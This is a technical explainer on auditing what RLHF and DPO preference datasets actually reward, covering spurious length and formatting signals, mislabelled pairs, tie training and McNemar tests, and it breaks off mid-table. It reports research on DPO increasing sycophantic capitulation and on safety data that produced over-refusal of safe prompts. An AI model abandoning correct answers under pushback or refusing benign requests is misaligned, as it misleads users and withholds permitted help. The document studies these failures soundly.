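# Auditing what a preference dataset rewards against what its designers intended

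## What does a preference dataset tell a model to prefer?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two responses, one marked chosen and one marked rejected. Developers use these datasets late in a language model's training, after it has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to follow instructions from worked demonstrations. The aim at this stage is to make honest answers more likely than flattering ones, for example, or safe refusals more likely than dangerous help. Writing an ideal answer to every prompt is slow and expensive, while comparing two existing answers is fairly easy, so comparisons became the usual training data for this stage.

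Developers train on the pairs in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. With either method, the model learns what the designers intended at this stage only to the extent that the pairs reflect it.

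### One pair and its label

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), reproduces a preference pair from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on answers from many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. The rejected response, from Flan-T5-XXL, gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The chosen response, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source.

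The chosen response was probably preferred for its accuracy, since Zuma left office in 2018. But it is also longer, uses full sentences, includes a warning that its information may be out of date, and refers the user elsewhere. The label records only which response was chosen, not why, so training could reinforce any or all of these properties.

A person supplied that label. In other datasets the label comes from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to label or compare responses. For Tülu 3, an open training recipe, GPT-4o scored responses from several strong models. The top scorer became the chosen response and a lower scorer became the rejected one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used neither a person nor an LLM judge to label pairs. In their best dataset, a model with 3 billion parameters wrote every chosen response and a model with 1.5 billion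 wrote every rejected one, because they assumed the larger model usually answers better. When they had GPT-4o relabel those pairs, it chose the larger model's response 80.5% of the time.

### Intention, recipe and result

Three features of a preference dataset are easy to confuse. The intended objective is the property the designers wanted the pairs to reward. The pair-building recipe is the procedure that produced the responses and determined which was chosen. The realized objective is the set of properties that actually separate chosen from rejected responses, and that training therefore reinforces.

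*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, gives an example of all three. Its developers wanted pairs that would improve the model's capabilities and general usability. Part of their recipe paired responses from Qwen3 32B, marked chosen, with responses from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B, marked rejected; another part used a GPT judge. Larger models also write longer responses, so the first kind of pair rewarded length, which nobody had intended. The developers noticed this and filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs so that the two responses differed by at most 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Because length is not part of the goal or the recipe, they could find the problem only by measuring the responses.

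### From pairs to a loss

The standard link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for paired contests such as matches between sports teams. Let x be the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected response, and r(x, y) the score of response y to prompt x. The model sets the probability that y⁺ wins to

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

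The function σ, known as the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. To fit a reward model, developers adjust its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss

L(reward) = − average over pairs of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to write the same loss without a separate reward model. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the language model in training gives to response y, and π₀(y | x) the probability under a frozen reference model, normally the same model before preference training. RLHF seeks high reward with a penalty for drifting from π₀, and a positive number β sets the size of the penalty. The model that best meets this goal gives each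 response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends on the prompt but not on the response. Put this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and Z(x) appears once on each side of the minus sign, so it cancels:

L(DPO) = − average over pairs of log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ).

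The language model now serves as its own reward model. A response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before.

Z(x) cancels because it depends only on the prompt. Adding any such quantity f(x) to the score of every response changes both scores in a pair by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same, and so does the loss. For this reason, Rafailov and colleagues treat reward functions that differ only by such a quantity as equivalent. Preference pairs can therefore show that one response is better than another, but not that either is good. For the same reason, the chosen response can become less probable during DPO training, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster, a side effect Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF.

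Geng and colleagues used a formatting experiment to isolate the effect of the difference between chosen and rejected responses. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headers per response. They trained it with DPO on pairs whose chosen response had three headers and whose rejected response had two, both fewer than the model's average. The average rose to 81.1, nearly one header for every word. When they reversed the labels, it fell to 1.1. When both responses had three headers, it barely changed, ending at 6.1. Training the model simply to imitate the three-header responses lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from examples with fewer headers than it usually wrote.

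### The first step of training

A simple reward model makes the role of differences exact. Let φ(x, y) be a list of numbers describing a response, called its features: its length, perhaps, or a 1 if it recommends checking a source and a 0 if it does not. Let θ be a list of weights, one per feature, and let the reward be the weighted sum r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). Write d for the difference φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻). The loss on one pair and its gradient with respect to θ are then

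loss = − log σ(θ · d), gradient = − σ(−θ · d) d.

Training moves θ against the gradient, that is, along d, by an amount that shrinks as the model comes to rank the pair correctly. Suppose all the weights start at zero. Every pair then has θ · d = 0, and σ(0) is one half, so all pairs count equally. One step of size η over the whole dataset gives

θ after one step = (η / 2) × the mean of ( φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻) ).

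The first step thus moves the weights along half the mean of chosen features minus rejected features. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for DPO, with an extra factor of β, in a simplified model whose features stay fixed during training. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) reached a similar formula for a narrower task, in which Llama-2-7B learned to answer yes or no to statements expressing various traits. The model learned traits faster when their positive and negative statements were further apart in its internal representation.

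For a yes-or-no property, the mean difference can be found by counting. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, both responses recommend checking a source in 300, neither does in 400, only the chosen response does in 200, and only the rejected one does in 100. The 700 pairs in which the responses agree contribute zero, so the mean difference is (200 − 100) / 1,000, or 0.1, and the first step rewards the recommendation slightly.

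### What the first step leaves out

This mean is a first approximation to the realized objective. It takes little compute and no training run. Its sign shows whether training initially favors more or less of each feature, though the result of full training can differ.

One reason is that features are correlated. Suppose that in 100 pairs the chosen response is always correct and the rejected one always wrong, and that the chosen response is longer in 75 pairs and shorter in 25. If correctness and being the longer response are each scored 1 or 0, the mean differences between chosen and rejected responses are 1 for correctness and 0.5 for length, so the first training step gives length half as much weight as correctness. As training continues, the model becomes confident about the 75 pairs where the correct response is longer, and they influence the weights less. The other 25 pairs keep pushing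 the length weight down. In the linear model, that weight settles near 0.55 while the weight on correctness keeps growing, so length still earns a little reward, but far less relative to correctness than it did after the first step.

That correction depends on the 25 pairs. If the correct response were always the longer one, a model could not learn from the dataset whether correctness or length was preferred, however long it trained. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) use causal inference to analyse this problem. Their examples include completeness and brevity, since complete answers are seldom short. They also observe that the value of a property can depend on the task; for example, a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing. A dataset with both kinds of prompt could reward brevity in one half and penalize it in the other,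 leaving the overall mean near zero.

The other reason is that real training starts from a pretrained model, which already has biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, changing only the base language model. Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success". Those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then persisted. The two came close together only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and a third family, built on Qwen, remained apart even then. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, similarly reports that reward models rank text from their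 own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do, even among models trained on the same source of preference data.

A preference dataset can also reward properties that no reader would notice in the pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, although they found no overt example of such behaviour in the training pairs. Training on only the pairs that set the large Qwen model against the small one gave 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs gave 0.6%. So the pairs did carry the signal, spread thinly over many responses that each look neutral. This is compatible with the derivation above. When Cai and colleagues apply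 the linear model to a real network, the features are the response's sensitivities to each of the network's parameters, which are billions of unnamed numbers. An auditor who measures length, refusals and accuracy covers only a few directions among them.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, who use a sparse autoencoder (a network that picks out a few nameable features) to describe preference data, split the making of a dataset into stages. With y₁ and y₂ for the two responses before anyone has marked them, the probability of any given entry is

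P(x) · P(y₁, y₂ | x) · P(label | x, y₁, y₂).

Building a preference dataset involves collecting prompts, generating responses to them, and having a person, a judge or a rule label which response is preferred. A measurable preference is a property that differs between the two responses often enough for the dataset to reward or penalize it. The prompts and responses determine which properties are measurable, before any labelling. An expressed preference is a property that predicts which response was chosen, so it also depends on the labels. A model can learn such a property even if the property did not cause the choice.

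Some users struggling with a loss would welcome a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one about giving grief time. If both responses in every pair are secular, the feature for religious comfort is zero for both, so the difference is always zero. The dataset would then give the religious reply no reward, even if every labeller would have preferred it. Collecting more labels on the same pairs would not help, because none of them includes a religious reply.

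In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide disagreement within each country over whether replies should lean towards traditional or secular values, and towards security or self-expression. They then drew ordinary samples of four responses each from 21 language models. On average, 15% of these sets contained at least one response expressing traditional values, and 30% contained at least one expressing security-minded values (which the researchers call survival values). Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised those shares to 60% and 53%. Models trained with standard methods, including DPO, learned both preferences poorly from the ordinary samples and much better from the deliberately varied ones.

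For a yes-or-no property, both kinds of preference contribute to the mean difference from the linear model. Let D be the share of pairs in which exactly one response has the property, and w the share of those pairs in which that response was chosen. The mean difference is then D × (2w − 1). A property that differs in 10% of pairs and is in the chosen response in 90% of those has a mean difference of 0.08, as does one that differs in 80% of pairs and is in the chosen response in 55% of those. The first step of training reinforces both equally, though a labeller would probably describe the first as a firm preference and might not be aware of the second.

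## How can a sensible recipe produce pairs that reward the wrong thing?

Many developers, including Tülu 3's, build preference pairs by scoring several responses to each prompt and pairing a high-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. These pairs can reward something the designers never intended. The scores may contain errors, or the responses may carry traces of the process that produced them. The rule for choosing two responses from the set may select pairs that differ in the wrong property. Even when every label is right, the better responses may tend to share an irrelevant property, such as being longer.

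### Wrong scores at the top of the scale

UltraFeedback is a widely used open preference dataset with about 64,000 prompts, each answered by four different language models. GPT-4 rated every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and separately wrote a critique with an overall score out of 10. Zephyr's developers used the overall score to build pairs for training their open chat model. They took the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

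In late 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, loaded the pairs into its own tool, sorted them by the score of the chosen response, and read those with the highest scores. Some of these responses were poor. When the staff compared GPT-4's critiques with the scores, they found highly negative critiques of responses scored 10. Some of the lowest overall scores had turned into the highest. A quick search found hundreds of such cases, and further work traced the problem to about 2,000 examples.

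That is a small part of the dataset, but a recipe that picks the top-scoring response magnifies this kind of error. Suppose 1% of responses wrongly receive the top score. With four responses per prompt, about 4% of prompts will have at least one such response, and it will nearly always be chosen. An error that turned a 5 into a 6 would seldom change which response is chosen. The resulting pairs are also worse than mislabeled close calls, because the chosen response may be the worst of the four. They keep their influence during training too, since the loss gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks against the label. These errors are at least easy to find, because they collect at the top of a sorted list, where a person who reads a few dozen examples will notice them.

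Argilla averaged the four aspect ratings instead of waiting for repaired scores, and marked the response with the highest average as chosen. Argilla says this changed the chosen response in about half of the cases. It then trained Notus, a 7-billion-parameter model, using the same DPO method as Zephyr. Argilla reports that Notus beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers to open-ended instructions, and on LM Eval Harness, a collection of automatically scored tests. The two models tied on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

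Notus is weak evidence about the effect of the score errors. About 2,000 bad examples could have affected at most about 3% of the prompts, but the new rule changed the winner in half of the prompts. Nearly all the changes therefore replaced one legitimate GPT-4 judgment with another. The improvement could have come from removing the errors, from the new definition of quality, or from both, and Argilla left open whether repaired overall scores would do better than the averages. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 of the pairs for safety, which neither rule scores separately.

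### A formatting marker that gives away the label

Even when the labels are right, the text of the responses can also make them too easy to predict. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case found while preparing data for reward models that reason before they judge. The data included Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a collection of roughly 80,000 pairs filtered for reliable preferences. About 30% of the collection, mostly mathematics and code, came from a source named magpie_ultra. Every rejected response from that source, and no chosen one, contained a chat-template marker, a special string that marks where a speaker's turn begins. The rejected responses were also typically multi-turn, and the chosen ones single-turn. One would expect this pattern if the model that wrote the rejected responses had often failed to stop and had written the next turns of the conversation itself.

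The designers want mathematics pairs to reward correct working, but a model can rank these pairs by checking only for the marker. Suppose one feature in the linear model from the previous section is 1 if a response contains the marker and 0 otherwise. The chosen response's value minus the rejected response's value is then −1 in every magpie_ultra pair. Correctness is much harder to detect, and some pairs may differ in it only slightly. In the earlier example about length, 25 of the 100 pairs lowered the length weight. No magpie_ultra pair has the marker in its chosen response, so none raises the marker's weight.

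The marker also stops the model from learning other things. Suppose the marker's weight has reached −5 and the other features still contribute nothing. The model then gives the chosen response a 99.3% chance of winning, and the factor that scales the pair's effect on every weight, including the weight on correctness, has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.007. The model has therefore almost stopped learning mathematics and code from nearly a third of its data.

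The failure would show up only on responses without the marker, which are mostly what a reward model scores in use. A search for mislabelled pairs would miss the problem, because the chosen responses may well be the better ones. A test on held-out pairs from the same source would also miss it, because the marker predicts the labels just as well there. Deleting the marker would not have been enough, since the number of turns also predicts most of the labels. Chen and colleagues dropped the whole source, which left them with about 54,000 Skywork pairs.

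### A good rule for picking may be a bad rule for pairing

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) proves that a scoring rule can succeed at picking the best of several responses but fail at building preference pairs. Developers often have a rule they trust for picking responses, and it is natural to use it to build pairs too.

In one task, a language model designs rocket engines to order. A design is feasible if a 3D printer can make it and it fits the available space. It succeeds if it is feasible and its mass is on target. A separate network gives each design a feasibility score F and a mass score M. The simplest way to rank designs is by a weighted sum, w·F + M.

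A made-up case with two designs shows what the weight does. Design A is feasible but has the wrong mass, so F = 1 and M = 0. Design B has the right mass but no printer could make it, so F = 0 and M = 1. Their totals are w and 1. If w is below 1, B becomes the chosen response, and if w is above 1, A does. Neither the feasibility scores nor the mass scores have changed, but the label has flipped. In general, two designs i and j change places at the weight

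w = − (Mᵢ − Mⱼ) / (Fᵢ − Fⱼ),

which is 1 for A and B.

If we add design C, which meets both requirements (F = 1 and M = 1), its total is w + 1, so the rule correctly picks it at every positive weight. If the recipe pairs the top design with the bottom one, the weight still affects what the pair rewards. At w = 0.5 the bottom design is A, which differs from C only in its mass, so the pair rewards the right mass but not feasibility. At w = 2 the bottom design is B, and the pair rewards feasibility alone. Checking only which design the rule picks would not reveal this difference, because it picks C at both weights.

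Cieślak and Łubiński's four-part Proposition 7 covers the general case, for a fixed set of responses and any fixed procedure that builds pairs from a ranking.

- The DPO loss and its gradient depend on the scoring rule only through the pairs it produces. For a weighted sum, those pairs change only at the crossing weights given by the formula above.
- Two rules can agree on the order within each component, or on the top k responses, and still produce different pairs if the recipe also uses responses ranked below the top k.
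- Suppose two rules produce equally many pairs and share a fraction o of them. Their losses then differ by at most βR(1 − o) and their gradients by at most 2G(1 − o). Here R is a limit on the size of the difference that β multiplies in the DPO loss, and G is a limit on the gradient from a single pair.
- If the loss is also convex and smooth, and the training steps are small enough, the weights after T steps of size η differ by at most 2ηGT(1 − o).

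Two sets of preference pairs with high overlap will therefore train a model similarly, at least for a while. Sets with low overlap may or may not do so, because different pairs can still reward the same properties.

To see how much this matters, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on several sets of engine pairs. The model wrote 16 designs for each of 1,000 orders, and a rule ranked them. The top four became chosen responses and the bottom four rejected ones, giving 4,000 pairs. Only the ranking rule changed between runs. The reference rule, a gate, ranked designs by mass score but placed any that looked infeasible at the bottom.

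The weight w = 0.005 was much worse for building pairs than for picking a single design. It had done best at picking on validation data. On designs from trained versions of the model, it captured 88% of the possible gain from choosing among 16, compared with 92% for a gate and only 10% for an equal weighting (w = 1).

| Rule that ranked the designs | Mean feasibility difference in the pairs | Mean mass-accuracy difference in the pairs | Pairs shared with the gate | Single designs that succeed after training | Success when a gate picks from 16 |
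|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.48 | 0.63 | 100% | 31.1% | 75.8% |
| w = 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 21% | 25.8% | 57.1% |
| w = 1 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 10% | 13.4% | 59.6% |
| w = 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 15% | 31.2% | 77.0% |

The first two columns of numbers explain most of the pattern. Pairs built with w = 0.005 differed a great deal in mass and very little in feasibility, and pairs built with w = 1 did the opposite. The researchers had predicted that w = 0.005 would come within 4 percentage points of the gate, but it fell almost 19 points short. w = 0.1, which rewarded both properties about as strongly as the gate did, matched the gate's results although only 15% of its pairs were the same as the gate's.

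A second experiment suggests that a recipe needs more than balanced differences. Three models wrote signal-processing programs for heart recordings, and the programs had to run within a device's limits on time and memory. Before training, the researchers fixed a procedure for finding the weight that best balanced the two differences. The resulting pairs did not work as well as the gate's for any of the three models, though only for Phi, an open model from Microsoft, was the gap larger than the variation between training runs. Phi reached 71.5% success with the gate's pairs and 52.3% with the balanced pairs. At least 97% of the usable programs from Phi trained on the balanced pairs were copies of a single program that ignored the particular request. Both intended properties had differed in the right direction and by similar amounts, but the model learned a shortcut that neither measurement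 had detected.

The problem also depends on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers required answers to be both correct and in a specified format. The weighted sum and the gate ranked responses so similarly that their pairs carried almost the same information, and the models trained on those pairs succeeded on 64.7% and 64.2% of attempts, respectively.

### Correct labels and an irrelevant property

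*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves that DPO will usually reward an irrelevant property if the property differs on average between chosen and rejected responses or is correlated with quality across pairs. This holds even when the better response is the preferred one, no stray marker identifies it, and the supply of data is unlimited.

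Their theorem rests on four assumptions. First, a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in the linear model of the previous section. Second, the features divide into causal ones, which determine how good a response is, and spurious ones, which don't affect people's preferences when the causal ones are equal. Third, training stays close enough to the reference model that a straight line can approximate the sigmoid. Fourth, no feature difference is an exact combination of the others.

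Let μ be the list of mean feature differences between chosen and rejected responses, and let Σ be the table of mean products of those differences, taken two at a time. The change in weights θ at the end of training then satisfies

Σ θ = (2 / β) μ.

With one causal feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length, this is easy to solve. Write a for the mean difference in quality and b for the mean difference in length. Let A and B be the means of their squares, and c the mean of the quality difference times the length difference. Then

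length weight / quality weight = (A·b − c·a) / (B·a − c·b).

The top line can be nonzero because of b, which Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias, or c, which they call correlation leakage. It equals zero only if both are zero or the two terms cancel.

Suppose the chosen response is always one unit better, and is one unit longer in 80% of pairs and one unit shorter in the other 20%. The mean length difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the first step of training gives length 0.6 times the weight it gives quality. But at the end of training, the formula gives length a weight of (0.6 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.36), which is zero. The terms cancel here because quality alone separates every pair by the same amount, so using length as well would not improve the fit.

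Real pairs include both close calls and easy ones. Suppose the quality difference is 0.5 in half of the pairs and 1.5 in the other half, and length still favours the better response 80% of the time in each half. The mean quality difference is still 1, but the mean of its square rises to 1.25. The ratio becomes (0.75 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.23, because length now helps separate the close calls. This figure depends on the straight-line approximation. With the exact loss, the relative weight of length would keep shrinking, as in the earlier example with 100 pairs.

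Correlation leakage is harder for an auditor to spot, because a dataset can reward or penalize a property even when the mean difference in that property is zero. Suppose the quality differences stay the same, but the chosen response is one unit longer in all the easy pairs and one unit shorter in all the close calls. It is then longer exactly half the time, the mean length difference is zero, and the first training step ignores length. But c is 0.5, and the formula gives −0.5, so training ends up penalizing length half as strongly as it rewards quality. The penalty widens the gap in the close calls, where the chosen response is shorter, and narrows it in the easy pairs, where there is gap to spare. Long training with the exact loss approaches the same ratio.

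The same distinction limits one way of correcting a dataset. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which uses preference training to update what a model knows, adds pairs of equally factual responses, labelled against the favoured style and weighted so that the mean difference in style is zero at the start of training. According to its appendix, leakage through correlation remains.

### Why equal pairs help

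Moya and colleagues propose a remedy called tie training, which changes the data but not the loss. A tie is a pair whose two responses are equally good but differ in other ways. The developers label each tie at random and mix the ties with the ordinary pairs.

Random labels make the average difference between chosen and rejected zero for every feature, so ties do not change the direction of the first step. They start to matter once the model has put some weight on length. Suppose the longer response in a tie leads by m for that reason alone. The label agrees with the model half the time, so the average loss is

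½ log(1 + e^(−m)) + ½ log(1 + e^m).

The average loss is 0.69 when m is 0, 0.81 when m is 1 or −1, and 1.13 when m is 2 or −2. A wrong guess raises the loss more than a right one lowers it, so training pushes m towards zero. It does not push the quality weight towards zero, because the two responses do not differ in quality.

Suppose half of the dataset in the example with close calls and easy pairs is ties, each with a length difference of one unit. The averages a, b, A and c all fall by half because ties add nothing to them, while B stays at 1. The relative weight on length drops from 0.23 to (0.1875 − 0.15) / (0.5 − 0.09), or about 0.09. The quality weight rises slightly.

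Moya and colleagues prove that, under one further technical condition, ties that differ in the spurious features reduce a model's overall reliance on those features. In the simplest case, where the features vary independently and by the same amount in ties and in ordinary pairs, the reduction is at least proportional to the share of ties, so if half of the pairs are ties, the spurious weights fall by at least half. Collecting more ordinary pairs does not have this effect, because it brings the trained model closer to the dataset's optimum, which already rewards length.

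They tested the theory in three settings. In linear models with five causal and five spurious features, the learned weights matched the predictions while scores stayed small, but larger scores required a correction. They then trained a small neural network on features scrambled together, so the input didn't show which were spurious. When a test reversed the correlation, the network chose the better option only about 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%.

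The third experiment trained a Llama model with a billion parameters to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details such as building age, lobby size and number of employees were closely correlated with quality in the training data. Ordinary DPO gave 92% accuracy on similar data, 74% when the irrelevant details were no longer correlated with quality, and 64% when they were associated with the worse hotel. With ties, the figures were 92%, 83% and 87%. When the tied hotels differed less sharply in the irrelevant details, the last figure was only 77%. Both versions with ties had the same number of pairs, so extra data alone cannot explain the gain.

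In these results, accuracy was 87% when the irrelevant details were misleading and 83% when they carried no information. If ties had merely reduced a positive weight on those details, accuracy should have been lower when they were misleading. Perhaps the ties pushed some weights below zero, or one test was easier than the other.

Developers who can train on only a limited number of ties have to choose which to use. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects ties from a fixed pool by estimating how each would influence a model's reliance on spurious features. Unlike pairs built to counter a known bias, such as pairs in which the better response is shorter, ties can reduce the weight a model gives to a property nobody has identified, as long as the tied responses differ in it.

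The hard part is finding responses that are equally good. Moya and colleagues built their hotels from known attributes, so they could calculate each one's value. They have not yet tested the method on natural preference data. With ordinary text, a person or an LLM judge would have to decide which responses tie. Suppose the judge treats one extra unit of length as worth 0.2 units of quality. Two responses will then seem equal to the judge when the longer one is worse by 0.2 units of quality for each extra unit of length. A model scores such responses equally when its length weight is 0.2 times its quality weight, so training on these ties would pull it towards the judge's bias.

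## How do you count what the chosen and rejected responses did?

People found several of the faults in the previous section only by comparing the two responses in each pair. The basic audit makes this comparison across a whole dataset, one property at a time. The result is the dataset's outcome composition, which counts what the chosen and rejected responses did, such as the number of pairs in which the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused.

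### From responses to a table

An auditor starts by defining the outcome precisely enough that two people would usually label a response the same way. A definition of "refused", for example, has to settle whether it covers a response that declines to explain how to make a drug but describes the drug's risks. The definition also has to separate outcomes that the designers value differently. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 chosen conversations from the "harmless" part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Crowdworkers had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and then picked the more harmful of two responses, and the other became the chosen one. Only 11.8% of the chosen conversations were acceptable, meaning the model refused on safety grounds or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because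 the model had failed, for instance by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. A simple count of harmful and harmless responses would have grouped the failures with the acceptable responses.

The auditor then labels every response, one at a time and in random order, without seeing which was chosen. A labeller who knows that a response won may look for reasons it deserved to. The rejected responses need labels too, because counting only the chosen ones, as Chehbouni and colleagues did, cannot show what the pairs reward. If the chosen response misunderstands the question, the pair rewards confusion when the rejected response was clear and harmful, but not when it was just as confused.

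Chehbouni and colleagues also trained small models on the dataset. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 Large refused 34% of safe prompts and used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs. After training on the "helpful" part alone, both figures were 0.1%. One would expect this difference if the pairs rewarded failure. But the models learned to imitate the chosen responses before DPO, and that alone could have caused it.

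After labelling both responses in each pair, the auditor sorts the pairs into a four-cell table by whether the chosen response has the property and whether the rejected one does. A pair is discordant if exactly one response has the property. Only discordant pairs contribute to the mean difference between chosen and rejected responses, and there may be few of them. According to *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), only 51,166 of the more than 300,000 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, a large safety dataset, contain one safe and one unsafe response. The researchers left out the other pairs when training a reward model for safety because including them lowered its accuracy on their test set.

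Finally, the auditor makes a separate table for each type of prompt and compares it with the table the designers would expect. It is best to write down the expected table before counting and to decide each prompt's type without looking at the responses.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants a model to answer benign requests and refuse harmful ones, and has 1,000 preference pairs, half of each kind. An audit gives this table:

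| | Rejected response complied | Rejected response refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen response complied** | 380 | 250 |
| **Chosen response refused** | 150 | 220 |

In 600 pairs, both responses complied or both refused. The other 400 pairs are discordant, with only the chosen response complying in 250 and only the rejected response complying in 150. The mean difference in compliance is (250 − 150) / 1,000, or 0.1.

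If the labels had nothing to do with compliance, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin, and one would expect about 200 each way. McNemar's test measures the departure from an even split. With b discordant pairs in one direction and c in the other, its statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

For fair coin tosses, b − c has a standard deviation of √(b + c), so the statistic is the square of the number of standard deviations between the result and an even split. It exceeds 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time. Here it is 100² / 400 = 25, which puts the result five standard deviations from an even split. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tries, so the dataset as a whole rewards compliance.

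Splitting the pairs by type of prompt changes the picture:

| Prompts | Chosen complied, rejected refused | Chosen refused, rejected complied | McNemar's statistic | Mean difference in compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (500) | 120 | 130 | 0.4 | −0.02 |
| Benign (500) | 130 | 20 | 81 | 0.22 |
| All (1,000) | 250 | 150 | 25 | 0.10 |

For benign prompts, the chosen response complies in 130 of 150 discordant pairs, as the developer would expect. For harmful prompts, the chosen response should be a refusal in nearly all discordant pairs, but it is in only 130 of 250. Training on this dataset would therefore teach the model to answer benign prompts but almost nothing about whether to refuse harmful ones. Those 250 pairs would act much like the randomly labelled ties in the previous section, leaving the model about as willing to help with harmful requests as before.

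Even this conclusion depends on how finely the auditor splits the pairs. If the 120 pairs were all about drugs and the 130 all about weapons, the dataset would teach a lot about both. But the more splits an auditor tries, the more likely one is to look striking by chance.

A large statistic does not mean a large effect. In a dataset with 40,000 discordant pairs, a split of 51% to 49% gives a statistic of 16, although the labels are close to coin tosses. The counts and the mean difference are better guides to what training will reinforce. If the auditor has labelled every pair correctly, both measures are exact, because the model will train on those same pairs. The test helps the auditor judge whether more pairs produced the same way would probably lean in the same direction.

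For small groups of pairs, the version of the test matters. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children examined before and after a transplant, of whom seven changed in one direction and one in the other. The standard test gives a p-value of 0.034. The exact test, which adds up coin-toss probabilities, gives 0.070. The mid-p test, a compromise, subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and gives 0.039. Across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs, the exact test had an average false alarm rate of only 2.0% when set to allow 5%, so it also misses real differences. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%, while the standard test averaged 4.3% and sometimes went slightly over. The paper recommends the mid-p test for general use. With hundreds of discordant pairs, as in the example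 above, the choice hardly matters.

All these versions assume independent pairs. Taking several pairs from one prompt breaks this assumption, since a single odd response can appear in all of them. A simple remedy is to keep one pair per prompt.

### A dataset that records its reasons

Most preference datasets do not record why a response won. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) presents a method that does, called Symbolic Preference Labeling. A language model describes each prompt and response by filling in a form, and fixed rules turn the form into a label. Anyone with the stored forms can recompute every label without running the model again.

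The language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, fills in ten attributes. Six describe the prompt:

- its topic, from a list of ten such as benign, self-harm or deception
- whether it states an educational or research purpose
- whether it concerns a specific historical event, period or person
- whether it is for a work of fiction
- whether it asks how to do something
- whether it asks for step-by-step instructions

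The other four describe whether the response is mainly a refusal, gives substantive information, includes warnings, or points to help such as a crisis line. Llama describes each prompt once, without seeing any response, and the same description applies to every response to that prompt.

Eight rules assign one of five verdicts based on combinations of these attributes. A topic is sensitive unless it is benign or "out of scope", a small leftover category for subjects such as gambling. A request is framed if it has an educational, historical or fictional setting, and operational if it asks for a method or steps. A response is substantive if it gives information and is not mainly a refusal.

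| Rule | Prompt | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Benign topic | Refusal | Unjustified refusal |
| R2 | Sensitive, framed, not operational | Refusal | Unjustified refusal |
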